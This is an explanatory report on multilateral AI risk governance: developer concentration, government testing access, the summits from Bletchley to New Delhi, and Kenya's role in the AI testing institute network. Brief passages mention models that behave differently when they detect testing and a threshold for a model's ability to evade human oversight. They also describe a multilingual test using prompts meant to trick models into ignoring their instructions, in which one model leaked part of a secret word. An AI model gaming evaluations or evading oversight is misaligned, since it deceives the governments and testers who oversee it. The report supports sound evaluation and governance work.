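# Including Frontier AI Companies and Countries Without Technical Visibility in Multilateral AI Risk Governance

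## Background: who builds frontier AI and which governments can examine it

In multilateral governance of AI risk, several governments work together to understand and limit the harm that advanced AI systems could cause. Only governments make the decisions, but a few private companies in the United States and China hold most of the knowledge governments need. Few governments can check what those companies tell them.

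### Frontier models and the companies that train them

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The same general-purpose model can write software and answer medical questions, whereas older systems did one job each. Because the best models keep improving, a workable definition has to compare a model with the current best. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines a system as frontier if its performance is no more than a year behind the best.

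A developer makes such a model by running an enormous amount of text, images and code through a network of adjustable numbers, called weights, on many thousands of specialised chips. Further training teaches the model to follow instructions and refuse some requests. The finished weights are, for practical purposes, the model, so anyone with a copy and enough chips can run it. Everyone else has to send requests to the developer's servers.

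The companies building frontier AI include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which are chiefly subject to American law, and DeepSeek, which is subject to Chinese law. A developer's home state is the country whose law it is chiefly subject to. The best recent figures on concentration come from the *Preliminary Report* that the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), a UN body of 40 experts, published on 1 July 2026. In 2025, institutions in the United States produced 59 notable AI models, institutions in China 35, and the rest of the world 13. Private firms produced 91% of these models. Of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters, 75% was in the United States, 15% in China and 10% elsewhere.

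The panel took the model counts from Stanford's AI Index. They cover "notable" models, a much wider class than "frontier" models, and 107 in a year is far more than the handful of frontier developers could have produced. Frontier development is probably more concentrated than the split of 59, 35 and 13. The computing figure covers only known clusters and records where the machines are, which may not be where their owner is based.

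AI chipmaking and AI expertise are also concentrated. For several steps in making AI chips, the panel found that a single company has 80% or more of the world market: ASML for the most advanced lithography machines, TSMC for leading-edge chip production, and Nvidia for chip design. UNCTAD's *Global collaboration for inclusive and equitable AI* (2025), a chapter in the *Technology and Innovation Report 2025* of the UN's trade and development body, reports that companies do most of the high-profile AI research but publish little of it in scientific journals. Corporate researchers contributed 3.8% of academic AI papers in 2023. Between 2004 and 2020, the share of new AI PhDs from North American universities who went to work in industry rose from 21% to 70%, so governments that want to hire people who understand these systems have to compete with the companies that make them.

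### Why only states are members

Chapter II of the United Nations Charter opens membership to states that accept the Charter's obligations. Companies cannot join, and most intergovernmental bodies follow the same principle. The usual justification is that a state can legally bind everyone on its territory and is accountable for what happens there, while a company can commit only itself. Under this arrangement, the home state represents the company, so the United States is a UN member and OpenAI can take part at most as a guest.

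Many AI forums call themselves multistakeholder, meaning open to companies, researchers and civil society as well as governments. In *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Natorski (2025) found that states were in charge at each stage, from setting the agenda to carrying out agreements. An expert group wrote the preliminary draft of UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics, and governments then negotiated the final text among themselves. At the request of the United States, states excluded observers from the most sensitive talks on the Council of Europe's AI convention. At the 2024 Seoul summit, companies signed their own pledge, separate from the declarations that ministers and leaders adopted.

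Poorer countries have reasons to defend this arrangement. Natorski notes that during talks on the UN's Global Digital Compact, the G77 and China (the main bloc of developing countries at the UN) insisted on a process led by states, with full and equal participation for all of them. Formal equality with other states gives a small country less influence when large companies have an equal say. It also has little else to bargain with because, as UNCTAD points out, technology companies may want good relations with the governments of big markets but need them much less with small ones.

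### Four levels of technical visibility

Technical visibility is a government's ability to find out, through its own tests or reliable disclosure, what a frontier model can do and how the developer built and safeguarded it. Four levels of visibility are enough to distinguish most cases.

| Level | What the government sees | Staff and time | Computing power | Whose consent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading what the developer publishes | Test results and policies that the company chose to write up | A few people able to read a technical report critically | Almost none | Nobody's |
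| Testing a released model | Behaviour of the public version, with its safeguards on | People who can design tests and keep replacing them | Usage fees, or the government's own chips for downloadable weights | Usually nobody's, though a developer can close an account |
| Testing before release | Several versions, some with safety filters off | A specialist team, for a few weeks to a few months per system | Modest; the developer's servers can run the model | The developer's |
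| Seeing internal information | Training and testing logs, safeguards, past incidents, staff interviews | A larger team for months at least, and for years at the deepest access | Substantial where the team repeats company tests or monitors continuously | The developer's, unless a law compels it |

The durations for the two most demanding levels follow Brundage and colleagues, who propose four assurance levels for audits of AI companies. Their levels are meant for private auditors and apply only loosely to governments. A ministry would have to hire such auditors or build a team with the same skills. Brundage and colleagues give durations but no budgets, so it is easier to rank the levels by cost than to estimate what each would cost.

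Reading published material takes the fewest resources but provides the least information. Brundage and colleagues observe that such material rarely gives the exact conditions of a test or reveals whether someone softened or withheld a bad result.

A country without a developer may contribute most by testing released models, because its testers may catch errors that a team in California would probably miss. The UN panel reports that models produce unsafe output more readily in languages with little machine-readable text than in English. Safeguards may also miss local patterns of misuse, such as a scam run through East African mobile-money platforms in a local language. The panel also cites a case in which machine translation into or out of Tigrinya, a language of Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides".

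Most of the expense of testing is staff. Testers have to keep writing new questions and keep them private, because models memorise published answers or score so close to perfect that a test no longer distinguishes between them. Some models can also recognise when they are being tested and behave differently. Outsiders who can test a model only after its release get access no earlier than people who intend to misuse it.

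Pre-release testing removes that last difficulty. At the lowest assurance level on the scale, auditors query several versions of a model through the developer's servers, read its written reasoning and switch off the filters that block dangerous requests. They can then learn what the model might do for someone who got around its safeguards. Auditors had run early pilots of this kind by January 2026. But auditors at this level still rely heavily on the company's own statements and learn very little about the company beyond the one system they test.

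They need internal information for that. The next level up adds samples of training logs, records of how the company divides its computing power, complete safety documents, and interviews with staff across several departments. The top two levels go as far as unannounced inspections and tamper-evident records, to detect a company that is actively trying to deceive. Neither level was technically feasible when Brundage and colleagues wrote, though they thought the first might become feasible in early 2027 if serious investment began soon. No government, however rich, could therefore count on an audit to rule out deliberate deception by a developer.

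### What downloadable weights add, and what they leave hidden

Some developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download, as with DeepSeek's V3 and R1 and the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families. A government outside the United States and China can run these models on its own machines, keep sensitive data in the country, and repeat a test as often as it likes without the developer watching. Nobody can withdraw a model once it has been downloaded. Researchers can also study the network's internal activity, which some newer methods for detecting dishonest behaviour require. With closed models, they can do this only if the developer grants deeper access.

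In the UN panel's classification, however, an outsider can adapt an open-weight model but cannot reproduce it, because the company keeps the training data and much of the training process private. The weights also do not include the developer's safety test results or a record of incidents. A government with the weights therefore has unusually good visibility at the second level but, for most purposes, none at the fourth.

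It also has to supply the chips, and a large model needs many of them. There is also a security risk, because other people can remove the safeguards by retraining the model, and the developer cannot detect or stop this.

### What developers choose to share

The UN panel describes the result as an information asymmetry between companies and society. Developers can see inside their own systems and also design most of the methods for evaluating them. The law requires some disclosures, but government experts mainly receive the test data that developers choose to share. The panel concludes that without the kind of rigorous independent assessment that medicines and aircraft go through, assurance of safety "largely depends on developer goodwill".

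This claim concerns who controls the flow of information, and it would hold even if every company were honest. Brundage and colleagues report that when developers let outsiders assess their systems, they usually do so under one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely sees. They add that developers can influence when the assessment happens, what it covers and what the assessors publish. A company that gives generous access under such a contract can still decide which questions the assessors ask.

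The panel finds that most countries, "including many advanced economies", lack the expertise to assess frontier models or take a meaningful part in governing them. Elsewhere in the same document, it makes the stronger claim that most governments in advanced economies lack the technical staff to keep up, but it supports this with a 2024 article in *International Affairs*, which is old for this subject. *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), by the UN's High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence, reports that Canada, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union had set up AI safety institutes or AI offices by September 2024. The weaker claim about "many" advanced economies still seems safe, because this list leaves out most of the rich world and having an institute does not guarantee access to a model.

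### The 118 countries outside the discussions

UNCTAD reported in April 2025 that 118 countries, mostly in the Global South, were party to none of seven major international AI initiatives. Almost every account of who is missing from AI governance cites this number, but some later accounts broaden the claim. UN Geneva (2025) presented the 118 as missing from global AI governance discussions altogether, and the UN panel repeated in July 2026 that they "are not engaged in major AI governance discussions".

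UNCTAD took the count from the High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence, which made it in 2024 and was measuring something narrower. It chose seven initiatives from outside the UN:

- the AI principles of the OECD (a club of mostly rich countries) and of the G20, both from 2019
- the group that drafted the Council of Europe's AI convention between 2022 and 2024
- a 2022 ministerial declaration of the Global Partnership on AI
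- a 2023 statement by G7 ministers
- the declarations of the Bletchley summit in 2023 and the Seoul summit in 2024

A country counted as a party if it had endorsed the text or, for the convention, joined the drafting. Belonging to the European Union or the African Union was not enough by itself. Of 193 countries, 118 had joined none of the seven texts, 21 had joined one, and the seven members of the G7 had joined them all. No other country could have joined all seven, because one was a G7 statement. The 118 included 48 of the 54 African countries, 44 of 54 in the Asia-Pacific group, 25 of 33 in Latin America and the Caribbean, one of 23 in Eastern Europe and none of the 29 in the Western group.

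The Advisory Body deliberately excluded UN texts, including two General Assembly resolutions from 2024 and the UNESCO recommendation, which every UNESCO member had adopted. Many of the 118 countries had therefore taken part in UN work on AI, but they had no part in the smaller forums where richer countries held most of their discussions about it.

Events have since overtaken the number. By mid-2025, Natorski found, the G7 had gathered 54 states and the EU into a "Friends Group" around its Hiroshima code for AI developers, with Kenya, Laos and Vietnam among them. The Week's *88 countries organisations adopt New Delhi Declaration* (2026) gives 61 signatories for the Paris summit of February 2025 and 88 for New Delhi a year later, including Bhutan, Ethiopia, Nepal and Tanzania. Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala then brought the New Delhi total to 91, according to IANS's *91 countries and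 global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026). These totals mix countries with international organisations, and many of the signatories were already among the 75 countries that had joined at least one of the original seven initiatives. Adding New Delhi to the sample would bring the figure below 118, but it is hard to say how far. (About 118 countries also attended the New Delhi summit. That is a coincidence.)

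The larger change is at the UN, which held the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva in July 2026. Brookings (2026) describes the meeting as convening all 193 member states. The phrase "118 countries outside" fairly described the position in mid-2024 but no longer does.

### Two inclusion problems and three questions

More governments have become members, but they do not learn what a model can do by joining. A country can endorse the New Delhi declaration and speak in Geneva and still have only the first level of visibility, which means it can only read what developers publish.

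The companies that build frontier AI have no seat where states make decisions about it, and most states that do have a seat lack the knowledge to use it well. Solving one of these problems need not help with the other. A forum could include chief executives and let them disclose nothing, or it could admit every government and leave them all equally uninformed. Money for poorer countries is not enough by itself either. The High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence estimated that a global fund for AI capacity-building (training, computing power, data and the like) would need $350 million to $1 billion a year, less than 1% of private AI investment in 2023. Such a fund could pay for a testing team, but the team would still need a developer's permission, or a law, to see anything before release.

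To judge a forum or a rule against both problems, it helps to ask three things about it.

The companies might be expected to provide test results, early access to a model, or notice of a serious incident, or only to have an executive attend. It also matters whether a law requires this or the companies have made a voluntary commitment, which is a published promise that no law or treaty enforces.

Information that reaches a company's home state, or a few well-equipped allies, may never reach countries with no frontier developer, such as Nepal or Tanzania. All governments can read published summaries, but these may contain nothing they could act on.

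In an international forum, a country that cannot examine frontier AI systems may be able to vote on a binding rule, help draft a declaration, or only make a short speech. Whatever the forum does, the country can refuse to buy or license a system at home, but it needs good information to make that decision well, and people can usually keep downloading the weights even if it refuses.

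## The AI summits from Bletchley Park to New Delhi

The best-known attempt to bring governments and frontier developers together is a series of summits that began in Britain in 2023 and continued in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi. The host government decides whom to invite, and each summit ends with a declaration that other governments can sign but that is not legally binding. Companies do not sign the declarations, but they signed separate promises at Seoul and New Delhi.

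### Bletchley Park, November 2023

Matt Clifford, one of the British planners, expected about 100 attendees because the venue was small and he wanted a tight focus, according to UKTN's *AI Safety Summit will be limited to 'about 100 attendees'* (2023). The guest list in the UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) had 27 foreign governments, along with universities, campaign groups, and companies including the Chinese firms Alibaba and Tencent. Of the 40 companies and industry bodies invited, 20 had their headquarters in the United States, according to UKTN's *US firms dominate AI Safety Summit attendees* (2023).

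Twenty-eight countries and the European Union agreed to the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). Ten of the 28 were low- or middle-income countries, including China, India, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda. The participants warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models, and were especially worried about cybersecurity, biotechnology and systems that people fail to control. They said frontier developers have a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety, including through testing.

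On the second day, a smaller group discussed how that testing would work. Ten rich countries and the EU met ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. The group did not include China or any other low- or middle-income country. According to the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), the participants agreed that frontier models should be tested both before and after release. Governments would ensure outside testing of models developed in their own countries, working with other governments that had "aligned interests and relevant capabilities".

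In the same statement, governments said they planned to share test results with other countries where a model would be deployed, if they could do so safely and appropriately. This plan could have mattered a great deal to a country such as Kenya, but it set no deadline and did not specify what governments would send. The testing government would also decide whether sharing was appropriate, so other countries could not insist on getting the results.

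Even the British government had trouble getting access to models before their release. Four major developers had agreed at Bletchley to allow such testing. In late April 2024, Politico reported that three of them had yet to give Britain's new AI Safety Institute access, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit*. This was less than six months after the summit, so the companies may have been slow rather than unwilling.

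### Seoul, May 2024

The same ten countries and the EU issued the leaders' declaration at Seoul, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). The next day, ministers from 27 countries and the EU, again without China, agreed a separate statement. The law firm Freshfields reports that they aimed to develop shared thresholds for severe risk, such as a model's ability to evade human oversight or help someone acquire a biological weapon. They hoped to have proposals ready for the Paris summit.

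Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Nine were American: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The others were Cohere from Canada, Mistral AI from France, Naver and Samsung Electronics from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu.ai from China. More organisations had joined by February 2025, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each signatory had to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit, explaining how it would manage severe risks.

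| Clause | What the company promised | How much room it kept |
|---|---|---|
| I | Assess a model's risks before deployment and, as appropriate, before and during training | It considers outside test results "as appropriate" |
| II | Set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable, and monitor how close a model comes | It sets the thresholds, with input from "trusted actors" such as its home government |
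| III | Explain how it will keep risks within the thresholds, including by protecting unreleased weights | It chooses the measures |
| IV | Set out what it will do if a model reaches a threshold and, in the extreme, not develop or deploy the model | It judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable |
| V | Keep investing in its ability to do all this, and take account of new standards and research | No minimum |
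| VI | Assign staff, responsibilities and "sufficient resources" | It decides what is sufficient |
| VII | Publish how it is carrying out clauses I to VI, and share more detail with trusted actors | It can withhold material that would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the public benefit |
| VIII | Explain how outsiders help to assess its risks, its framework and whether it follows that framework | It can answer that they do not |

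Clause IV is the strongest promise companies made at any of the summits, because a company that kept it might have to abandon a very profitable model. Clause VII matters more for countries without a frontier developer. Its examples of trusted actors are a company's home government, which the text defines as the government of the country where the company is headquartered, and a body appointed by that government. The United States could therefore expect details that Kenya would not get, unless a company chose to trust Kenya as well.

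The companies also affirmed some current good practices, such as red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) and public reporting of what a model can and cannot do. They promised only to "work toward" sharing information.

The commitments included no inspections to verify compliance and no penalties for breaking them. Anyone can check whether a company has published a framework, but checking whether the company follows it would require internal records that companies rarely release. Hickok, Mohan and colleagues (2026) also found in *Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits* that the summit series has no permanent secretariat and no system for tracking promises from one summit to the next.

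### Paris, February 2025

Almost 60 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission endorsed the Paris statement. The ministers at Seoul had hoped to bring proposals on risk thresholds to Paris, but the statement was mainly about sustainability, human rights and inclusion, according to *For People, Planet, and Progress* (Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2026), a collection of essays from the think tank Carnegie India.

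The United States and the United Kingdom refused to sign the statement, for nearly opposite reasons. The British government objected that it was unclear about global governance and did too little about AI's effect on national security. The American vice president told the summit that governments should talk more about AI's opportunities, and that excessive regulation in Europe could hold back innovation.

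### New Delhi, February 2026

India opened its summit to the public, and about 600,000 people came, along with delegations from more than 100 countries. Attendees told NBC News that far more people could get in than at earlier summits, but that fewer of the top government and business leaders who make policy were there (*India's AI summit draws global leaders, big pledges and some chaos*, 2026). The chief executives of Alphabet, OpenAI and Anthropic still attended. Chinese participation was "almost nonexistent", according to one participant quoted in *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism*, because the dates overlapped with Chinese New Year.

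By March 2026, 92 countries had endorsed the New Delhi declaration, including the United States, the United Kingdom, China and Russia. Most of the declaration concerns access to AI: cheaper computing power, shared examples of successful uses, training for workers, and energy efficiency.

Singh and colleagues count thirteen companies that signed a separate set of New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. The Asia Group's *The Big Picture* names eleven of them: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, and the Indian developers BharatGen, Gnani AI, Sarvam AI and Soket. *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (Nolan, 2026) describes two promises. The companies would publish anonymised, aggregated information on how people use their systems, to help policymakers understand the effects on jobs and productivity. They would also strengthen testing in languages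 and cultural settings that developers have neglected, especially in the Global South.

At Seoul the companies had promised to set limits on risk in advance and to hold back any model that exceeded them. The two New Delhi promises include no such commitment and concern models that people already use or soon will. They do offer poorer countries something that Seoul did not. Models are less safe in neglected languages, so better testing could prevent harm. A labour ministry in Tanzania could also learn from usage figures if the companies publish them by country. But the companies will run the tests and compile the figures themselves.

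Stuart Russell, a leading computer scientist, told Nolan it was "a good sign" that there were any commitments, and hoped they would lead to binding agreements. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, complained that people had urgently discussed child safety, national security and loss of control in the corridors, but none of these topics had reached the official outcome. The companies are supposed to report their progress through existing channels such as the Hiroshima reporting framework, which is also voluntary.

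### Did the promises weaken as more countries joined?

Singh and colleagues counted how often each summit's main declaration refers to safety.

| Summit | Endorsed by | References to safety |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | 15 |
| Seoul, 2024 (leaders) | 10 countries and the EU | 14 |
| Paris, 2025 | 57 or 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission | 6 |
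| New Delhi, 2026 | 92 countries, the EU and a UN agricultural fund | 0 |

Word count is a crude measure, especially as the New Delhi declaration's section on "secure and trusted" AI covers some of the same ground, but the declaration's wording on risk is also clearly weaker than Bletchley's. According to the text in Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact*, governments recognised "the importance of security in AI systems, industry-led voluntary measures", technical solutions and policies that enable innovation. They did not mention catastrophic harm, biotechnology or loss of control, and they gave frontier developers no special responsibility.

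It is less clear that the extra countries caused this. If numbers were the main problem, the ten leaders at Seoul should have produced a stronger text than the 28 countries at Bletchley, but the count hardly changed. The 27 countries in the ministers' group at Seoul set perhaps the most specific goal of the series, shared risk thresholds. The companies' promises also changed, although no more companies signed at New Delhi than at Seoul.

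A change in American policy seems to explain more than the size of the summits does, since a smaller summit would still have had to satisfy the American government. The United States belonged to both small groups, refused to sign at Paris, and then accepted a text at New Delhi that does not mention safety. In his speech there, Michael Kratsios, the White House's director of science and technology policy, rejected centralised oversight of AI and encouraged other countries to build on American technology instead.

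The hosts' choices mattered too. India wanted to discuss practical uses of AI and access to it, partly because many developing countries care more about these than about frontier risks. To that extent, wider attendance probably pushed risk down the agenda. India still addressed risk through one of its working groups, which proposed a shared collection of safety-testing tools for the Global South. With only four summits, all held while American policy was changing, nobody can cleanly separate these causes.

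### The argument for a small group, and the replies

Shortly before Bletchley, *The Case for Including the Global South in AI Governance Discussions*, by Sumaya Nur Adan of the British research organisation the Centre for the Governance of AI, set out why rich countries might prefer to talk among themselves. A small group of similar countries can agree faster than a large one, which may never agree. Only a few countries host leading AI companies, so an agreement between them might remove much of the global risk. Rules made by a small group can also spread later. Many countries copied the EU's data protection law, and a global minimum tax plan that began in the OECD and G20 grew to include more than 130 countries.

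Bella Wilkinson of the think tank Chatham House made a similar case at New Delhi, in a session that Digital Watch's *Smart Regulation Rightsizing Governance for the AI Revolution* (2026) transcribed. She called global consensus on AI "a no-go" in the current political climate. She proposed starting with coalitions on particular problems, such as how to verify what developers are doing, and expanding them through multilateral bodies once they worked.

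Adan accepts that small meetings have a place, but thinks rich countries undervalue inclusion. Her main reply is that as development gets cheaper and knowledge spreads, many more countries will eventually have the AI capabilities that only a few have today. A single country that fails to act can then undermine everyone else. Her example is biological design tools, AI systems that could help someone make a biological weapon. They need relatively little computing power, and if one country lets somebody publish a dangerous one, people everywhere can use it.

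She also argues that countries are more likely to keep to rules they helped to write. The Multilateral Agreement on Investment and the Anti-Counterfeiting Trade Agreement, both led by rich countries, seem to have faltered partly because the countries left out did not trust them. Adan is cautious about this history, and the minimum tax shows that a small start does not always end badly. If Western governments exclude poorer countries, she adds, China may organise them instead. Those countries also have useful expertise, for instance from labelling training data. Finally, these systems affect people all over the world, so it is unfair to leave most of their governments out.

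Which side is right depends on the risk. The case for a small group is strong when the developer and its home state are in the best position to prevent the harm, as with the theft of an unreleased model or a loss of control during training. An agreement between the United States and China would cover most of this danger. Nepal's signature would add little, although Nepal might still suffer from an accident.

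It is much weaker for dangerous tools that many people can build and for models whose weights anyone can download. In these cases, every country that fails to act leaves a gap, and a rule that only ten countries follow may do very little. Misuse of a closed model falls in between, because the developer can block a scammer's requests from any country, but only local police can arrest the scammer.

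The small groups that actually met do not fit the argument about producers very well, because they left out China, one of the two main home states of frontier developers. Their members were rich countries on friendly terms, which made agreement easier.

### Who gets to shape the texts

A country can sign a declaration without having influenced it. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (Okolo and Raji, 2026) reviews treaties, standards and major meetings and finds "a glaring absence of Global Majority leadership". The term refers to countries in Africa, Asia, the Caribbean, Latin America and Oceania that have been economically marginalised and whose people others have treated as racial minorities. Britain, South Korea and France had led the summits up to that point. Okolo and Raji also note that Argentina, Costa Rica, Mexico, Peru and Uruguay helped negotiate the Council of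 Europe's AI convention, but no Global Majority country was among its 16 signatories in July 2025.

At most eight countries, all of them rich, endorsed the main declaration at all four summits. Only ten countries joined the leaders' declaration at Seoul, and two of them, the United States and the United Kingdom, refused to sign at Paris. The absence of poorer countries reflects who was invited to Seoul more than what those countries wanted. When African governments held their own summit in Rwanda in April 2025, 49 of the African Union's 55 members endorsed its declaration on AI.

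Okolo and Raji object to a process in which poorer countries take no active part or sign agreements that others have already drafted. They propose rotating leadership, as in the G7 and G20, and regional working groups with real power to make decisions. They also want to train officials and pay for travel, because a government gains little from a seat in a working group if it cannot send an expert.

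### The trade-show criticism

Some policymakers told Nolan that the New Delhi summit often felt more like a trade fair than a diplomatic meeting. India's electronics minister expected more than $200 billion of investment in AI and related technology over two years. The Indian conglomerates Reliance and Adani announced investments of $110 billion and $100 billion over longer periods, and Microsoft said it was on pace to invest $50 billion across the Global South by 2030.

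Hickok and colleagues complain more broadly that the summits often display industrial strength when they should be debating governance. Campaigners and researchers had plenty of sessions at New Delhi, but these had little connection to the talks on the declaration. The organisers excluded civil society altogether on the day of the Indian prime minister's speech, when heads of state and senior executives attended. Global Partners Digital's *The AI Governance Void* (2026) criticised the host's "visible cosiness" with companies whose investment it wanted. It also found the programme so scattered that it was hard to build a coalition around any one proposal.

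These critics are campaigners who want a larger role themselves, but their account of who was allowed into which room is specific and believable. Their evidence that companies shaped the outcome is more circumstantial. They show that executives had much better access than campaigners to a government that wanted their money, and that the declaration that followed praised voluntary, industry-led measures. They do not show that a company wrote or deleted any line of the declaration.

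The organisers can reasonably defend inviting companies and welcoming their investment. In *Leading Global Artificial Intelligence Governance from Outcomes to Impact* (2026), the South Centre, a think tank run by developing countries, praises New Delhi for putting those countries' concerns at the centre and giving more people a voice than any earlier summit. For a country that lacks computing power, a data centre may be worth more than another paragraph on frontier risk. Companies can add that only they have the usage data they promised to publish, so a summit without them could not have obtained it. These arguments do not explain why campaigners had to stay outside while executives were in the room, or why nobody checks afterwards whether the companies keep their promises.

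### Geneva in 2027

Switzerland will host the next summit in Geneva in 2027. The United Arab Emirates has announced that it will co-host that summit and hold the following one in 2028, but Hickok and colleagues wrote in March 2026 that nobody had confirmed this. The summits have no open procedure for choosing hosts and no agenda that lasts beyond one summit, which makes it hard for groups with small budgets to prepare. Hickok and colleagues also worry that fewer people from poorer countries will come to Geneva without a deliberate effort to bring them.

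Singh and colleagues see little interest, especially among the leading AI countries, in a global watchdog like the International Atomic Energy Agency. They suggest that Switzerland instead start talks on a shared scientific institution modelled on CERN, the physics laboratory near Geneva that many governments fund together. The institution would independently audit AI models, including for local conditions, and developing countries could use its testing tools without paying for their own full laboratory.

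## The network of government AI testing institutes and Kenya's place in it

Some governments already test AI models and compare their methods through AI safety or security institutes, though on a much smaller scale than a shared laboratory like CERN. These are public bodies whose technical staff evaluate models, research ways to reduce the risks and share what they learn with the rest of government. Britain set up the first one in November 2023. Sengupta (2026) notes in *AI Governance, Safety and Infrastructure* that the institutes differ in emphasis. Singapore's, for instance, concentrates on testing in several languages. Britain renamed its institute from "Safety" to "Security" in February 2025 and narrowed its priorities.

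### Ten members, including one developing country

The institutes launched an international network in San Francisco in November 2024, according to the British and American governments, though Sengupta dates it to the Seoul summit six months earlier. The members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Kenya sent its special envoy for technology, Philip Thigo, and was the only African member, according to Kenya News Agency's *Ambassador Thigo Leads Kenya's Participation in Historic AI Safety Network Launch*. The network's first topics were AI-generated content, the testing of foundation models (large models that people adapt for many uses) and risk assessment, according to KBC's *Kenya Joins Inaugural International AI Safety Network in San Francisco*.

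In December 2025 the members dropped "safety" from the network's name. It is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain coordinates it, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The British AI Security Institute's account of a 2026 meeting in Seoul, *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), lists the same ten members, so Kenya is still in the network and no other low- or middle-income country has joined. India has not joined, although it announced its own institute in January 2025.

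The network's new name describes its work fairly well. In Seoul it completed its first guidance for evaluators, which covers how to choose a test, keep results comparable, bring out a model's full ability and keep proper logs. A new institute in Nairobi can use this guidance instead of developing its own from scratch. But the network gives technical advice and does not decide whether a developer may release a model. Sengupta calls Kenya's membership "significant symbolic progress" and adds that large gaps in capacity remain.

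### How the United States and Britain get early access

Pre-release testing depends on separate agreements, each between one developer and one government. The American institute, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It announced its first agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024 and has since renegotiated them to match the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. A spokesperson quoted in Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called the agreements "MOUs" (memoranda of understanding), which are usually not legally binding.

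CAISI added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* gives an unusually clear picture of the access involved:

- CAISI evaluates models before the public can use them, and continues to study them afterwards.
- Developers frequently supply versions with reduced or no safeguards.
- Some testing can take place in classified settings, and experts from other American agencies may take part.
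- By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on models that developers had still not released.

The announcement mentions information-sharing, but it refers only to American evaluators and describes no procedure for passing results to the network's other nine members. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that the administration finalised a voluntary testing framework in August 2026 but has not published it. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the administration later refused to give key documents about the framework to a campaign group that had sued for them. A Kenyan official therefore cannot look up whether the framework allows CAISI to share a result with Kenya.

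Britain has had similar early access from the leading developers, but it too relies on their consent, and it also needs American consent. In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to the British institute until the US government had tested them, according to Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*. An American official said the government wanted to secure its own systems before partners received the models, and added, "Because they're American companies". Anthropic had already withheld its Mythos 5.1 model from the British testers. It was the second time in a month that the company had not submitted a model, according to Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*.

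The restriction seems to have lasted less than three weeks. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed it, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), though neither the White House nor the two companies immediately confirmed this to Reuters. The episode still showed Britain that its access depended on American approval, even though it is a close ally and has what Bloomberg calls the best-funded government-backed AI body in the world.

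Kenya has neither the British institute's arrangements with developers nor its budget. Nothing the network's members have published gives one member the right to use another's early access to models, or even to see the results. Governments announced a plan at Bletchley to share test results, but the network has not made this a rule. As far as outsiders can tell, membership gives Kenya methods and colleagues but no early access to frontier models.

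### The joint test in ten languages

Kenya takes part in the network's joint tests. The American, British and Singaporean institutes led the network's first pilot just before the San Francisco meeting, as a proof of concept for international testing, according to the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024).

The second exercise is the most informative for countries such as Kenya. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes how every member except the United States tested two models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages. The languages were English, Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili (Swahili), Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. Anyone could download the weights of both models, so the exercise needed no developer's permission.

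The testers began with 699 English prompts. Some asked for help with violent or other crimes, copyright violations or breaches of privacy, and 251 tried to trick the model into ignoring its instructions. The institutes translated these into the other nine languages, producing more than 6,000 new prompts, and native speakers checked the translations. Singapore then ran the prompts through both models. A third AI model and people who knew the language both marked the answers as acceptable or not, and the human verdict counted when they disagreed.

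On average, the human markers accepted 85.1% of one model's answers and 73.7% of the other's. Vij and colleagues do not say which model was which. Results in other languages were usually a little worse than in English, but within about 10 to 15% of the English score. The models were weakest on the tricks. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one model gave an acceptable answer to only about half of them.

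The Kenyan team found that the models often mixed Kiswahili with English, misread the question or repeated it. Some answers gave part of the forbidden information before refusing. In one case, the model promised not to reveal a secret word and disclosed part of it in the same answer. The two models differed by up to 31 percentage points in some categories. Their names were withheld, so a ministry cannot use this gap to choose between them, but the gap is a good reason to test every model under consideration for a Kiswahili service.

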